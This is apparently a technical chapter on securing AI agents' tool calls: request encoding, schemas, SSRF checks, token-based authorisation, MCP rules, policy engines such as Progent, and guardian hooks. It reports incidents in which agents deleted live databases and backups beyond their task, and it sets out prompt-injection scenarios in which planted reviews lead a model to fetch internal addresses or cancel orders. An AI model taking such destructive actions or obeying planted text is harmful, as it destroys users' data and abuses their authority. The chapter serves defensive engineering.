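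In July 2026, an AI agent wiped a live database without writing any SQL to do it. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676*, the Claude Opus 5 agent was repairing the structure of a personal project's database when it ran a command from Prisma, a database toolkit. The command compares two versions of a database's structure using a scratch database, but the agent gave it the address of the live database instead. Prisma empties the scratch database before it starts, as Antipov (2026) explains in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, so the command wiped all 22 tables. Two of them disappeared entirely because the project's outdated files didn't mention them. The developer could restore most of the content from backups.

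A query parser would not have caught this, since Prisma wrote the SQL. Antipov reports the usual advice to require confirmation for dangerous commands, but an engineer might easily have approved this command because its name suggests a harmless comparison. *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, a forum post by azarapersi, describes a person making the same error by hand. A login without permission to delete tables would have prevented both deletions. The agent needed that permission for its repairs, but only on a test copy.

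Will Madden of Prisma argues in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (2026) that such cases are failures of tools more than of agents, and that people should be able to delegate database work safely. He has a point, because a tool that erases whatever database it is given will eventually be given the wrong one. Earlier that month, Prisma (2026) had extended what it calls an AI safety checkpoint to another command that can discard data.

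Database permissions can't stop an agent from deleting the storage that holds the database. In April 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor was working on a test environment for PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, the agent used a broadly scoped access token to delete the live database's storage volume and its backups at the hosting company Railway. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account by Abdelwahab, shows that a single request was enough. A token limited to the test environment would have prevented the deletion.

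A Railway customer asked the platform's built-in agent to analyse a connection error, and it deleted the database and its disk, according to johanstivenrengifo's 2026 report, *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*. Read access would have been enough for the analysis.

PocketOS got its data back. Tom's Hardware reports that users could already undo a deletion within 48 hours on Railway's website, but deletions through its API, which agents use, took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

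## Model-written requests to other services

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database did it with a single web request. The shop's refund tool also sends a web request, to the payment company. The model supplies an order number, an amount and a reason, and the handler builds the request from them. The payment company accepts the request because it carries the shop's key.

### From arguments to a request

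To call a function in the same program, code needs only the function's name and arguments. A web request takes more assembly. Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, point out that the code has to combine an address, a method such as GET or POST, and parameters that can go in four places: the path, the query string, the headers and the body. The method and the address together identify the endpoint, which is the operation the service will perform. A refund might look like this:

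```
POST /v1/orders/118734/refunds?notify=yes HTTP/1.1
Host: api.payments.example
Authorization: Bearer <the shop's key>
Content-Type: application/json

{"amount_cents": 4000, "reason": "damaged"}
```

The order number is in the path, and the query string after the question mark asks the company to notify the customer. A header carries the key, and the body holds the amount and the reason. Each part has its own syntax, so a character that is harmless in one can change the meaning of another:

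| Part | What has a special meaning | How to insert a value |
|---|---|---|
| Path | `/`, `?`, `#`, and two dots between slashes | Percent-encode the value, and check its format |
| Query string | `&`, `=`, `+`, `#` | Let a library build it from names and values |
| Header | A line break | Reject any value that contains one |
| JSON body | Quotation marks and backslashes | Let a library write the JSON |

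Suppose the handler inserts the order number directly into the address:

```python
url = f"https://api.payments.example/v1/orders/{order_id}/refunds"
```

Suppose a customer writes "Can I have a refund for order 118734?" and the model copies the question mark along with the number. The address for the refund request then ends in `/orders/118734?/refunds`. The payment company's server treats everything after the question mark as the query string, so the request goes to `/orders/118734`, the address of the order itself. In some APIs, a POST request to that address edits the order. The customer would get no refund, and the request might overwrite the order's recorded amount.

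Percent-encoding replaces a special character with a percent sign and a number:

```python
from urllib.parse import quote

url = f"https://api.payments.example/v1/orders/{quote(order_id, safe='')}/refunds"
```

If the handler percent-encodes the order number, the question mark becomes `%3F`, so the payment company looks for an order called "118734?" and reports that none exists. The order number is still wrong, but the request goes to the endpoint the developer chose. As with a shell command, the handler has to encode each value, with the right encoding for its part of the request, before joining the parts. A percent-encoded apostrophe in a JSON body would arrive as the literal text `%27`.

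FastMCP, a Python framework for building MCP servers, had this flaw until version 3.2.0. One of its components reads an OpenAPI specification, a machine-readable description of a web API, and offers the operations in it as tools. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-32871* (2026), the component inserted path values without encoding them and then called a function that treats two dots as a move up one level. A value containing two dots could therefore send a request, with the server's own credentials, to an endpoint that wasn't in the specification. A developer who offered only harmless operations might still have exposed the administrative ones. The flaw has a severity score of 10, the highest possible.

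The recommended fix is the `quote` call shown above. GitLab lists the full stop among the characters it encodes, but Python's function does not encode it. Encoding the slashes prevents a value from moving the request up several levels in the URL path, but a value of just two dots could still move it up one. The shop should therefore also check that an order number is six digits.

### What a schema guarantees

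A JSON schema describes the fields that a tool call must contain. For refunds, the shop might use this one:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_id":     {"type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{6}$"},
    "amount_cents": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 500000},
    "reason":       {"type": "string", "enum": ["lost", "damaged", "returned"]}
  },
  "required": ["order_id", "amount_cents", "reason"],
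  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

Constrained decoding, the technique behind OpenAI's strict mode, forces the model's output to fit such a schema. At each step the model gives every token *j* in its vocabulary a probability *pⱼ*. The software then checks which tokens could continue a valid output. It sets *mⱼ* to 1 for those and to 0 for the rest, and picks the next token from the adjusted probabilities:

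```
p′ⱼ = mⱼ pⱼ / (m₁p₁ + m₂p₂ + … + mₙpₙ)
```

For example, when the model reaches the value of `reason`, only tokens that begin "lost", "damaged" or "returned" keep a probability above zero. The model has to output one of these three values even if it would otherwise have written "customer is angry".

OpenAI's developer guide *Structured Outputs* shows that a schema can enforce permitted values, text patterns, and minimum and maximum numbers, as well as types and required fields. OpenAI's fine-tuned models don't support the pattern and number rules. Output can still fail to match the schema if the model refuses the request or reaches its length limit partway through. The handler has to treat both cases as errors and must not try to repair an incomplete refund request.

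Checking a call against the schema doesn't establish whether its values are right. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a $40 order. The order record gives the total as 4000, in cents, but the model treats this as dollars and multiplies by 100 to convert it to cents. It requests 400,000 cents, or $4,000. The shop sells furniture for up to $5,000, so the schema allows a refund of that size and the call passes validation.

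Several experiments have measured this difference between form and content. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five small models on 14 tasks. Depending on the model, 78.6% to 100% of outputs fitted the schema without constraints, and all did with them. The constraints eliminated some errors, such as prices written as text instead of numbers. But when a task required a web search and an email, the smallest model requested only the search. Constraints did not correct this, because the schema accepted a list with one call. Another model produced both calls and got full marks, though the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

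Chavan's set of tasks was small and hand-made, but *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a standard benchmark, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. The Llama and Mistral models tested already wrote valid calls every time, and adding a schema changed their accuracy by 0.0 percentage points. For Qwen3-8B, adding a schema raised the share of valid calls by 15.5 points and accuracy by 5.5.

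Larger gains are possible when a model doesn't know an API well. Maninger and colleagues turned OpenAPI specifications into constraints and had open models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, write code for web requests. With the constraints, the models never used addresses, methods or arguments that the API doesn't have. When the models had to choose the endpoint themselves, correctness roughly tripled on average from 13%, so many requests were still wrong. The constraints contained only what the specifications stated formally, so they would omit any limit that an API's documentation mentions only in ordinary text.

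Constraints can even make an error harder to notice. Without them, a model that makes a mistake might produce a malformed refund call, which the harness would reject. According to *The Constraint Tax* (2026), constraints hurt when they turn such visible failures into "valid wrong decisions". This is most likely when the schema leaves out the correct answer. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) gives the example of software that makes a model choose one of ten tools, with no option to use none, so a legal question might lead to a call to a weather service. If the shop's harness requires a tool call for every message, it should offer "none" as a choice. Otherwise, a customer who writes "thank you" could set off a refund.

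Optional fields need similar care. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) reports a call that, despite constrained decoding, left out an optional argument the model could have inferred. Some payment services treat a refund request without an amount as a request for a full refund. OpenAI's strict mode requires every field, so developers who want an optional one have to let the model write null. The refund handler should reject a null amount.

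### Checks against the shop's own records

The shop's code has to catch the $4,000 refund, because only the shop knows what the customer paid. Whether this customer may have a refund on this order at all is a question of authorisation. Once the code has settled that, the handler can check the request itself. In this sketch, `database`, `orders` and `payments` stand for the shop's own code:

```python
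def refund(args: dict):
    if set(args) != {"order_id", "amount_cents", "reason"}:
        raise ValueError("missing or unknown field")
    amount = args["amount_cents"]

    with database.transaction():
        order = orders.lock(args["order_id"])
        record = order.pending_refund()
        if record and record.amount != amount:
            raise ValueError("another refund is still in progress")
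        if not record:
            if not 0 < amount <= order.paid - order.refunded:
                raise ValueError("amount exceeds what is left to refund")
            record = order.add_pending_refund(amount, args["reason"])

    return payments.send(record, key=record.id)
```

The first check rejects unknown fields. The schema already forbids them, but the handler can't assume that every call came through constrained decoding, because another program may call it or a developer may switch to a model without strict mode. Unknown fields matter most when the handler forwards all its arguments to the payment company. An extra field that the company recognises, such as a currency or a destination account, would take effect even though the shop never meant to let callers set it.

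The comparison with `order.paid` stops the $4,000 refund. It also accounts for earlier refunds, so after a refund of $25 the model can request at most $15 more. The shop could also add a fixed limit, for instance by sending any refund over $200 to a member of staff.

Repeated requests are a problem even when each one is correct. The payment company might issue a refund but take too long to respond, so the harness reports an error and the model tries again. The handler therefore saves the refund as pending before it sends the request, and includes the record's number as an idempotency key, which many payment services accept. A service that receives the same key twice returns the first result without paying again. The shop's code has to create the key, because a model might write a new one for each attempt. The lock on the order prevents two simultaneous refund calls from reading the same balance.

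| Refund call for a $40 order | Schema | Handler |
|---|---|---|
| Amount written as "forty" | Rejected | Not reached |
| Amount of $4,000 | Accepted | Rejected |
| Full refund, requested again after a timeout | Accepted | Sent with the same key, so the company pays once |
| Full refund, requested again after it succeeded | Accepted | Rejected |
| $40 when only a $10 item was damaged | Accepted | Accepted |

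The shop can prevent the last mistake by having the model name the damaged item instead of the refund amount. The handler can then look up the item's price and allow one refund per item. This also catches a repeated partial refund, which the code above would accept as a new one while money remained on the order.

### When the model chooses the address

The refund tool always contacts the same company, but some tools let the model choose where a request goes. Suppose the shop wants a photo of the damage before it pays a refund, and adds a tool that fetches the photo from a link in the customer's message. The link could point to a machine inside the shop's network.

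Getting a server to send a request to such an address is called server-side request forgery (SSRF). *Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)* (2026), a University of Wisconsin textbook chapter, gives two reasons why it works. The server is already behind the firewall, where other machines may not require a password because outsiders supposedly can't reach them. The server may also attach its own credentials automatically. In 2019, an attacker used SSRF against the bank Capital One to get credentials from the cloud metadata service, an internal address where a rented server can look up its own settings and keys. The attacker obtained the data of more than 100 million people.

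An agent makes this easier because the attacker doesn't have to send the link. A product review can lead the model to write the address, as the planted concert review did in Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's experiment.

auth-fetch-mcp, an MCP server that fetches web pages, had a simple version of the flaw. Two of its tools fetched any address they received. GitLab's *GHSA-hv85-774v-26fg* (2026) lists cloud credentials and internal services among the things a caller could read this way. The developers added a check for internal addresses, but it missed one way of writing them. An older IPv4 address can appear inside the newer IPv6 format, and the check didn't recognise a server's address for itself in that form. According to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-49857*, version 3.0.2 decodes such addresses before checking them.

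### Checking the address in order

The shop can do better by checking an address in several steps. The first is to require HTTPS and compare the host with a short list of permitted hosts, as MDN's *Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)* recommends. Requiring HTTPS also excludes addresses that refer to files on the server. Microsoft's MarkItDown MCP server, which converts documents to text, accepted those too, according to *Otto Support*, a post by the security company Bishop Fox. The handler must parse the address and compare the whole host name, because checking only the first few characters would also accept a longer name that an attacker owns. If customers upload their photos to one service, the list has one entry. A tool meant to read any public web page can't have such a list and depends entirely on the later steps.

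Next, the handler looks up the host name's network address. It has to check this address as well as the name, because anyone who owns a domain can point it at an internal machine. Include Security's *Mitigating SSRF in 2023* (2023) explains why it isn't safe to check the address and then pass the original link to an ordinary fetching function. The function looks up the name again, and the domain's owner can return a different address the second time, a trick known as DNS rebinding. The checking code and the fetching function may also parse an unusual link differently and find different hosts.

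The handler should therefore connect to exactly the network address it checked. Syed's (2026) individual draft for the internet standards body IETF, *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, likewise requires the check at connection time. HTTPS also gives some protection, since an internal machine can't normally present a valid certificate for the attacker's domain.

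The third step is to refuse every internal address range, including private networks, the server's address for itself, and the range that contains the cloud metadata service. Such lists are easy to get wrong. The MCP Registry, a public catalogue of MCP servers, refused to connect to internal addresses when it verified who owned a domain, but GitLab's *CVE-2026-44430* (2026) records that its check missed three kinds of IPv6 address. A photo tool probably doesn't need IPv6, so the shop can avoid this kind of mistake by letting the tool connect only over IPv4.

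A permitted address may respond with a redirect, an instruction to fetch a different address. PraisonAI's page-reading tool blocked internal addresses in the original link but not in redirects, according to an advisory on GCVE's *CWE-918* page. Syed advises against following redirects by default. If the shop's photo service relies on redirects, the handler should repeat all the earlier checks for each new address and stop after two or three redirects.

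The last step is to restrict outbound traffic through the operating system or the container in which the tool runs. Bishop Fox notes that an attacker gains nothing useful from SSRF if the server has no route to internal services, even when the other checks fail. The shop's assistant needs to reach the order database, so the photo tool should run as a separate process without that access. This restriction is the one most likely to keep working despite a programming mistake.

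Of these steps, only the first, the list of permitted hosts, prevents data from leaving. A model that has read text planted by an attacker could put a customer's address into a link to the attacker's website. Blocking internal addresses would not stop that request, because the website is public.

A request's destination can also come from outside the tool call. mcp-atlassian, a widely used MCP server for Atlassian's office software, read the Atlassian service's address from a header in the incoming request without validating it. This let anyone on the same network redirect the server's requests until version 0.17.0 added a list of permitted domains. An MCP server for the monitoring program Grafana read a similar header. SC Media's *Grafana fixes critical SSRF flaw affecting Grafana MCP servers* reports that a caller could also control the request's method, path and body, and read the response.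 The payment company's address never changes, so the shop can keep it in a configuration file that no caller can override.

### Passing the response on

The payment company's response goes back to the model and may include text from strangers, such as a note a customer attached to a payment. The assistant might then write a summary for a second agent that does the shop's accounts. The summary is untrusted input for that agent, and any tool calls the agent makes are new model output that needs its own checks.

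Syed describes how an attack could spread from one agent to another. A planted instruction leads one agent to call an internal tool and then delegate a task to a second agent, which inherits the first agent's trust and interacts with an outside service under the first agent's identity. Syed says the pattern needs further analysis and gives no measured cases, but each step uses a connection that companies already build.

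Checking a refund for one system doesn't make it safe for the next. A customer's note can be a valid JSON string and still be unsafe in a database query or on a web page, so each handler has to validate and encode it again for the system it sends the note to. The shop can reduce the risk by passing on only the refund's record number. The accounting software can then look up the amount in the shop's database, where neither a planted note nor an inaccurate summary can change it.

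## Authorisation by the system that receives the call

Suppose customer 17 asks for a refund on order 118734, a $40 lamp that arrived broken, and the model writes 118735 in the tool call. Order 118735 also cost $40, but it belongs to customer 23. The call fits the schema, the amount doesn't exceed what customer 23 paid, and the handler encodes the order number correctly. The payment company then sends $40 to customer 23, who never asked for a refund. Validation and encoding can only establish that a call is well formed, and the shop's code never checked whether customer 17 was entitled to a refund on that order.

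This kind of failure, which OWASP calls excessive agency, rose from sixth place in its 2025 list to third in 2026. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of the security vendor Zenity says that expert judgement and the record of real incidents agree most clearly on excessive agency.

### One account for every customer

The support assistant is a confused deputy, because someone can trick it into using authority they don't have themselves. Its one key at the payment company can refund any order the shop has ever taken, but each customer is entitled to refunds only on their own orders. Every request carries the shop's key, so the payment company can't tell which customer a refund is for, or whether the model made a typing error.

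The shop's website has the same power, but the code behind its refund page can identify the logged-in customer and check that they own the order. The assistant's handler can't make this check if the harness gives it only the function name, order number, amount and reason that the model wrote. Some program has to hold the key, so the shop can't remove the authority altogether. It can, however, ensure that every call carries the identity of the customer behind it, and that the service acting on the call uses that identity to decide whether to allow it.

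### From login to verdict

The identity comes from the login. The web server stores the customer's number in her session, and the harness keeps the session beside the conversation instead of relying on the prompt to carry it. When the model requests a refund, the harness exchanges the session for a token, a signed statement that the shop's identity service issues for this one task. The token might contain these fields:

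```json
{
  "sub": "customer-17",
  "act": {"sub": "support-assistant"},
  "aud": "https://refunds.shop.example",
  "scope": "refund:request",
  "iat": 1796472000,
  "exp": 1796472300
}
```

The `sub` field names the customer, and `act` names the program acting for her. Naming both follows official advice. In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes countries told organisations to treat agents as distinct principals, meaning parties with their own identity and rights, according to Trent (2026), in *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. The shop can then give the assistant fewer rights than the customer has:

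```
allowed = rights(customer 17) ∩ rights(assistant) ∩ scope(token)
```

For example, customer 17 is allowed to change her delivery address on the website. If the shop doesn't want its chatbot to change addresses, it doesn't give the chatbot that permission.

The other fields limit the damage if someone steals the token. It works only at the refund service (`aud`), only for refund requests (`scope`), and only for the 300 seconds between `iat` and `exp`. The harness attaches the token to the request and keeps it out of the model's context, since anything there could end up in a reply.

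If the assistant delegates part of the job to a second agent, the next token should record that delegation too. Otherwise the second agent appears to act on its own authority. *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) proposes that every agent action pass checks of identity, scope, chain of delegation and compliance with policy before it runs.

The payment company can't decide whether customer 17 may have this refund, because it doesn't know the shop's rules or which of the shop's customers is logged in. The shop therefore needs a small refund service of its own, and this service should be the only program that holds the payment key. It decides as follows:

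```python
def authorise_refund(token, order_id, amount_cents):
    claims = verify(token, audience="https://refunds.shop.example")
    order = orders.lock(order_id)
    if (order is not None
            and claims["scope"] == "refund:request"
            and order.customer == claims["sub"]
            and order.refunded + amount_cents <= 20_000):
        return order
    raise PermissionError("refund not permitted")
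```

The `verify` function checks the signature, the expiry time and the audience, and raises an error if any of them is wrong. The scope establishes that customer 17 may request refunds. The comparison with `order.customer` establishes that she may request one for this particular order, and it stops the refund on 118735. The chatbot that gave out other customers' addresses to anyone who supplied an order number lacked this comparison. (Row-level security makes the same comparison inside the database.)

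The function refuses by default. Only one path through the code allows a refund, so an unknown order, a missing field or an expired token returns an error and no refund. A function that listed forbidden cases would allow any case its programmer forgot, as denylists for shell commands do. The refusal has the same wording whether the order belongs to someone else or doesn't exist, so nobody can use it to discover which order numbers are real.

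### The identifier that the model must not supply

A developer might skip the token and give the refund function a `customer_id` argument for the model to fill in. The handler would then compare that ID with the ID of the order's owner, which looks like the same check.

Suppose the model looks up order 118735, reads that it belongs to customer 23, and calls the refund function with both numbers. The handler confirms that the order belongs to that customer and issues the refund. Both values came from the model, so the check shows only that the model was consistent. An attacker could get the same result by typing "I am customer 23", much as users in the 2023 SQL experiments got past a privacy rule by claiming to be someone else.

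AuthZed, which sells authorisation software, advises that an MCP server should decide for itself who may call which tool, whatever the client reports. A field in which the model states that the user is a manager, or that a colleague has already approved the refund, would be worthless as evidence, just like a customer number supplied by the model.

The model can safely supply the order number, because the refund service checks it against an identity that the model didn't write. The same holds when an employee handles a refund for a customer on the phone. The token names the employee, and the service uses the customer number only to find the records the employee wants to work on.

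### Refund requests and their verdicts

Suppose the shop lets customers request up to $200 per order through the assistant, and lets support staff refund up to $500 on orders in a case assigned to them. The refund service can then settle each of these requests from the token and the shop's own records:

| Caller | Action | Object | Limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer 17, through the assistant | Refund $40 | Order 118734, her own | $200 per order | Allow |
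| Customer 17, through the assistant | Refund $40 | Order 118735, customer 23's | Own orders only | Refuse |
| Customer 17, through the assistant | Refund $450 | Her own order for a sofa | $200 per order | Refuse and refer to staff |
| Employee, through the assistant | Refund $450 | The same sofa, in the employee's case | $500 per order | Allow |
| Customer 17, with a token for order lookups | Refund $40 | Order 118734, her own | Scope excludes refunds | Refuse |
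| The assistant, with no user's token | Refund $10 | Any order | No rights of its own | Refuse |

The refusal in the last row matters if the shop later runs the assistant as an overnight job with nobody logged in. A developer might give that job a general right to issue refunds, which would bring back the confused deputy problem.

### Tokens in the Model Context Protocol

If the refund service is an MCP server, the protocol's rules cover part of this. They build on OAuth, a widely used standard in which an authorisation server issues tokens and other services accept them. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) explains that an MCP deployment may involve a user, a host program and several clients and services. A token meant for one service can therefore easily end up at another.

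The Model Context Protocol's revision of 28 July 2026 binds each token to an audience, meaning the server it is intended for. According to the protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), a client must name the server it wants a token for, and a server must reject any token issued for a different server. The binding works only if the authorisation server supports it. Short token lifetimes are recommended but not required.

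The specification also forbids token passthrough, in which an MCP server accepts a client's token without checking that it was issued to that server, and then forwards it to another service. Suppose the shop's refund server forwarded customer 17's token to the accounting service. The accounting service would have to accept tokens meant for the refund server, and anyone who obtained one could use it to call the accounting service directly. The refund server must instead get a separate token from the accounting service's authorisation server.

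According to *OAuth in MCP* (2026), the specification leaves whoever builds the server to decide how that second token should represent the customer, and there is an open request for explicit support for exchanging a user's token for one that acts on the user's behalf. A refund server could comply with the token rules, rejecting every misdirected token and forwarding none, and still be a confused deputy because it calls the payment company with one key that refunds any order.

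The specification's section on confused deputies covers a narrower problem. Some MCP servers act as go-betweens and use one fixed identity with an outside authorisation server. An attacker with a stolen authorisation code can exploit this to get a token without the user's consent, so such a server must ask for consent for each newly registered client. This requirement protects the user's account but wouldn't stop the refund on order 118735.

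Some MCP servers follow none of these rules. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025), the previous revision, made authorisation optional and excluded local servers that reach the harness through standard input and output. Under a later draft from Model Context Protocol, these servers should take credentials from their environment. This is reasonable on a developer's laptop, which has one user. On a server that handles thousands of customers, it usually means one shared credential, so the shop has to pass on each customer's identity some other way.

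Companies also have trouble implementing the parts that the specification does cover. AuthZed's *MCP and OAuth 2.1* cites Obsidian Security's finding that only 4% of authorisation servers support dynamic client registration, which lets new clients sign up automatically. The gap pushes teams towards workarounds that can let attackers take over accounts. AuthZed adds that even a correctly issued token only proves identity and can't limit what an authenticated agent does with its access. The company sells a product that sets those limits, but it is right that an audience check doesn't establish who owns the resource an agent is acting on.

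### Policy engines outside the model

The rules in `authorise_refund` are short enough to stay in the code. With forty tools and several kinds of user, similar rules would be scattered across many handlers, where nobody could easily review them together. Companies often move them into a policy engine, a separate program that receives a structured question and returns a verdict. A draft standard from the OpenID Foundation (2025) gives the question a common form, in which the code about to act asks whether a specific request may access a specific resource. In Cedar, an open-source policy language, the shop's rule for customers might look like this:

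```
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { resource.owner == principal && context.total_cents <= 20000 };
```

Here the handler supplies `total_cents`, which is the amount already refunded plus the new request. Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits.

Policy engines are mature and always return the same decision for the same request, but Microsoft points out that they contain no model of an agent's loop. A developer still has to decide when to consult the engine, what information to collect, and how the harness should enforce the decision. The rule above also does not take the task into account. It would let the assistant refund all of customer 17's orders even if she had complained about only one lamp.

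Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that fits the rules to each task. A model reads the user's request and writes a policy for it. For customer 17's complaint, the policy might contain one rule for refunds:

```
allow refund when order_id == "118734" and amount_cents <= 4000
```

Ordinary code then checks every tool call against the policy, without using a model. It applies the rules that forbid calls before the rules that allow them, and blocks any call that matches no rule. By default, the agent receives an explanation when a call is blocked and can try another way to finish the task.

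The first message doesn't always reveal everything a task requires, so a model may propose changes to the policy as tool results come in. Those results can contain planted text, which makes the changes risky. If *A(P)* is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, and *P′* is the proposed replacement, Progent distinguishes two cases:

```
A(P′) ⊆ A(P)     narrowing, takes effect at once
otherwise        expansion, needs approval
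```

An SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions, checks whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one would not. If it would, the change counts as an expansion. Lowering the refund limit from $40 to $25 only narrows the policy, but adding order 118735 expands it, whatever reason the model gives. The agent's permissions therefore can't grow without approval, even if planted text has completely misled the model that writes the policy.

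The team tested Progent on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer:

| Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy kept for the whole task | 2.5% |
| Policy updated, every expansion accepted | 1.0% |
| Policy updated, a person reviews the first policy and each expansion | 0% |

Most of the benefit came from the first policy, which the model wrote before it read any untrusted text. The 1.0% result comes from a setting meant to imitate a careless user who approves everything. The distinction between narrowing and expansion has no effect there, so the figure measures how well GPT-4o wrote the rules, not how much the approval step adds.

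On ASB, a second benchmark, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones, and handwritten rules stopped all of them. The shop could avoid this problem by offering only tools it has chosen itself.

On both benchmarks, agents completed about as many harmless tasks with Progent as without it, and the drop was marginal with some other models. Agents completed fewer tasks when the first policy stayed fixed than when it could change. A cruder defence, which removed whole tools without looking at their arguments, reduced usefulness more than Progent did and let more attacks through. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so a person reviewing the expansions would not have been asked often. These results come from benchmark tasks with an older model, though Progent also did well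 in the independent tests from June 2026.

There is a difficulty for the shop, because Progent assumes an honest user and treats only tool results as potentially hostile. If a dishonest customer asks for a refund on order 118735, the model may write a policy that allows exactly that. Progent has a remedy in what it calls generic policies, fixed rules that a task's policy can't override. But its rules refer only to tool names and arguments, so they can't look up who owns an order. The harness would have to get customer 17's order numbers from the database at the start of the session and write them into a rule:

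```
forbid refund when not (order_id in ["118690", "118702", "118734", "118801"])
```

This works for four orders but would be clumsy for an employee with access to thousands. The refund service already has the records, so it should check ownership, with a task policy as an extra restriction before the call reaches it.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises two further concerns about Progent: its guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, which people often get wrong, and hostile tool results might loosen the rules through an update. The solver detects any loosening, so the outcome depends on whoever decides whether to approve it.

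### OWASP's Agent Control Standard

A policy engine for agents needs the harness to stop before each action and ask. Many harnesses already allow this through hooks, which are points where outside code can run, but each has its own format. The Agent Control Standard (ACS) defines a common one. It became public on 27 May 2026, according to Fogel (2026), in *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents*, and OWASP announced that September that it had received the standard as a donation. Security vendors had a large part in it. Fogel's company, Pillar, was a founding contributor, and 01net's *Agent Control Standard Launches Open Framework for Runtime Governance of AI Agents* identifies a co-creator as the chief technology officer of Zenity. (Microsoft has a separate Agent Control Specification with the same initials.)

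The Agent Control Standard is a message format between the harness and a separate program called a Guardian Agent. In version 0.1.0, the harness and the guardian must first agree on what each supports. The harness must then report at least the start and end of a session, the user's message or other trigger, each tool call, each tool result and the agent's reply. The standard also defines optional hooks for events such as writing to memory or starting a second agent.

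The guardian returns one of five verdicts for each event: allow, deny, modify, ask or defer. It could use "ask" to refer a $450 refund to a member of staff. Every request carries an identifier and a time, and the guardian must reject repeats so that nobody can record an approved refund request and reuse it.

The core also requires a running record in which each entry's hash depends on the entries before it, so a later change to one entry breaks the chain. The chain needs to cover only information about each step, so it might prove that a refund call took place without proving the amount. The optional ACS-Audit profile adds a hash of the request's contents, which a shop that pays out money should want. Other profiles cover monitoring, an inventory of the agent's components, signatures and records of where data came from.

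The format leaves the shop to write the rule for who may have a refund and to make sure the guardian has the facts it needs. In OWASP's *Supported hooks*, which documents a closely related specification called AOS, the sample message for a tool call contains the tool, its inputs, the agent and the session, but no user, although the sample for a user's message does include one. A guardian that received the tool-call message would have to identify customer 17 through the session. That message also has a field for the model's reasoning. Planted text could have shaped that reasoning, so it shouldn't influence the verdict, though it can help an investigator later.

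Enforcement also depends on the harness, which has to call the guardian and apply its decisions. A script that contacts the refund service directly would not trigger the hook. A guardian is useful for applying the same rules to many agents, but the refund service still needs its own check.

### When permissions are not enough

Many outside services offer only broad permissions. The token the agent used to delete PocketOS's database, for example, had wide rights at Railway. A developer can't check access to individual objects if the service's tokens don't distinguish between them. The shop can put its own service in front, as with refunds, but somebody has to write and maintain one for every outside system. For a tool that few people use, it may be more sensible not to connect the agent.

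It's also hard to predict what an agent will need. The shop's customers have a few regular tasks, but an agent helping an engineer find out why payments are slow might need three logs and a configuration file, or something nobody thought of. If the system refuses too often, people tend to widen the permissions and leave them that way. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes the result as an agent with more capability than its intended authority. Granting temporary permission for one task avoids some of this, and Progent's low share of expansions suggests that requests for it needn't be frequent.

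It is harder to block an action that the user is entitled to take but doesn't want. Suppose customer 17 also has a $150 desk on order. She asks the assistant about her broken lamp, and text planted in a product review leads the model to cancel the desk order. The ownership check allows the cancellation because the token correctly identifies her and the order is hers to cancel.

A policy written for this task would probably block the cancellation, because she mentioned only the lamp. If she had asked the assistant to sort out whatever was wrong with her orders, the policy would have to be broader and might allow the cancellation. Shi and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. Their example is an attacker who persuades an agent to favour the attacker's product over other valid choices.

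Permitted actions can also add up. Fifty refunds of $40 on fifty of a customer's own orders each fall within the $200 limit, but together they total $2,000. The refund service can catch this by keeping a monthly total for each customer and referring further requests to staff once it reaches, say, $300.

For the desk, the shop can ask customer 17 to confirm the cancellation on a screen that the order service fills in with the item's name and price from its own records, so the model writes none of the text. The shop could also delay the cancellation by an hour and email her in the meantime so that she has time to reverse it. Neither measure requires the shop to work out what she wanted. A system that tracks where each value came from could go further and refuse to let a product review determine which order the assistant cancels.

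## Sandboxes and data-flow tracking for commands and code

The refund service can decide on each call because the call names an action and an order. A whole program is rarely so easy to check. When a manager asks the assistant to chart November's refunds by product, the model writes a page of Python that adds up the figures and draws the chart, and the shop's server runs it. Encoding can't help here, but the shop can limit what the program can reach while it runs and track which data may have influenced each of its effects.

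### Two early evaluators

Early language models were bad at arithmetic, so LangChain had a component, LLMMathChain, that made the model translate a question into Python and ran the result with `exec`, a built-in function that executes any Python code. MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) records that prompt injection could use this to run arbitrary code. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) gives the flaw a severity score of 9.8 and lists all versions up to 0.0.131 as affected.

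LangChain fixed the vulnerability in version 0.0.142, according to Safety, a database of vulnerable software packages. LangChain's later code requires numexpr, a library for numerical expressions. Numexpr's `evaluate` function passed its input to Python's `eval` without cleaning it properly, so it did not limit input to the much smaller language it appeared to accept. *CVE-2023-39631*, a page from the security company Wiz, dates the discovery to July 2023, which means the same component was found vulnerable twice in four months. OSV's *GHSA-f73w-4m7g-ch9x* lists LangChain 0.0.308 as the patched release.

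A calculator needs only numbers and four operators, so a developer can parse the expression and do the sums without any evaluator:

```python
import ast, operator
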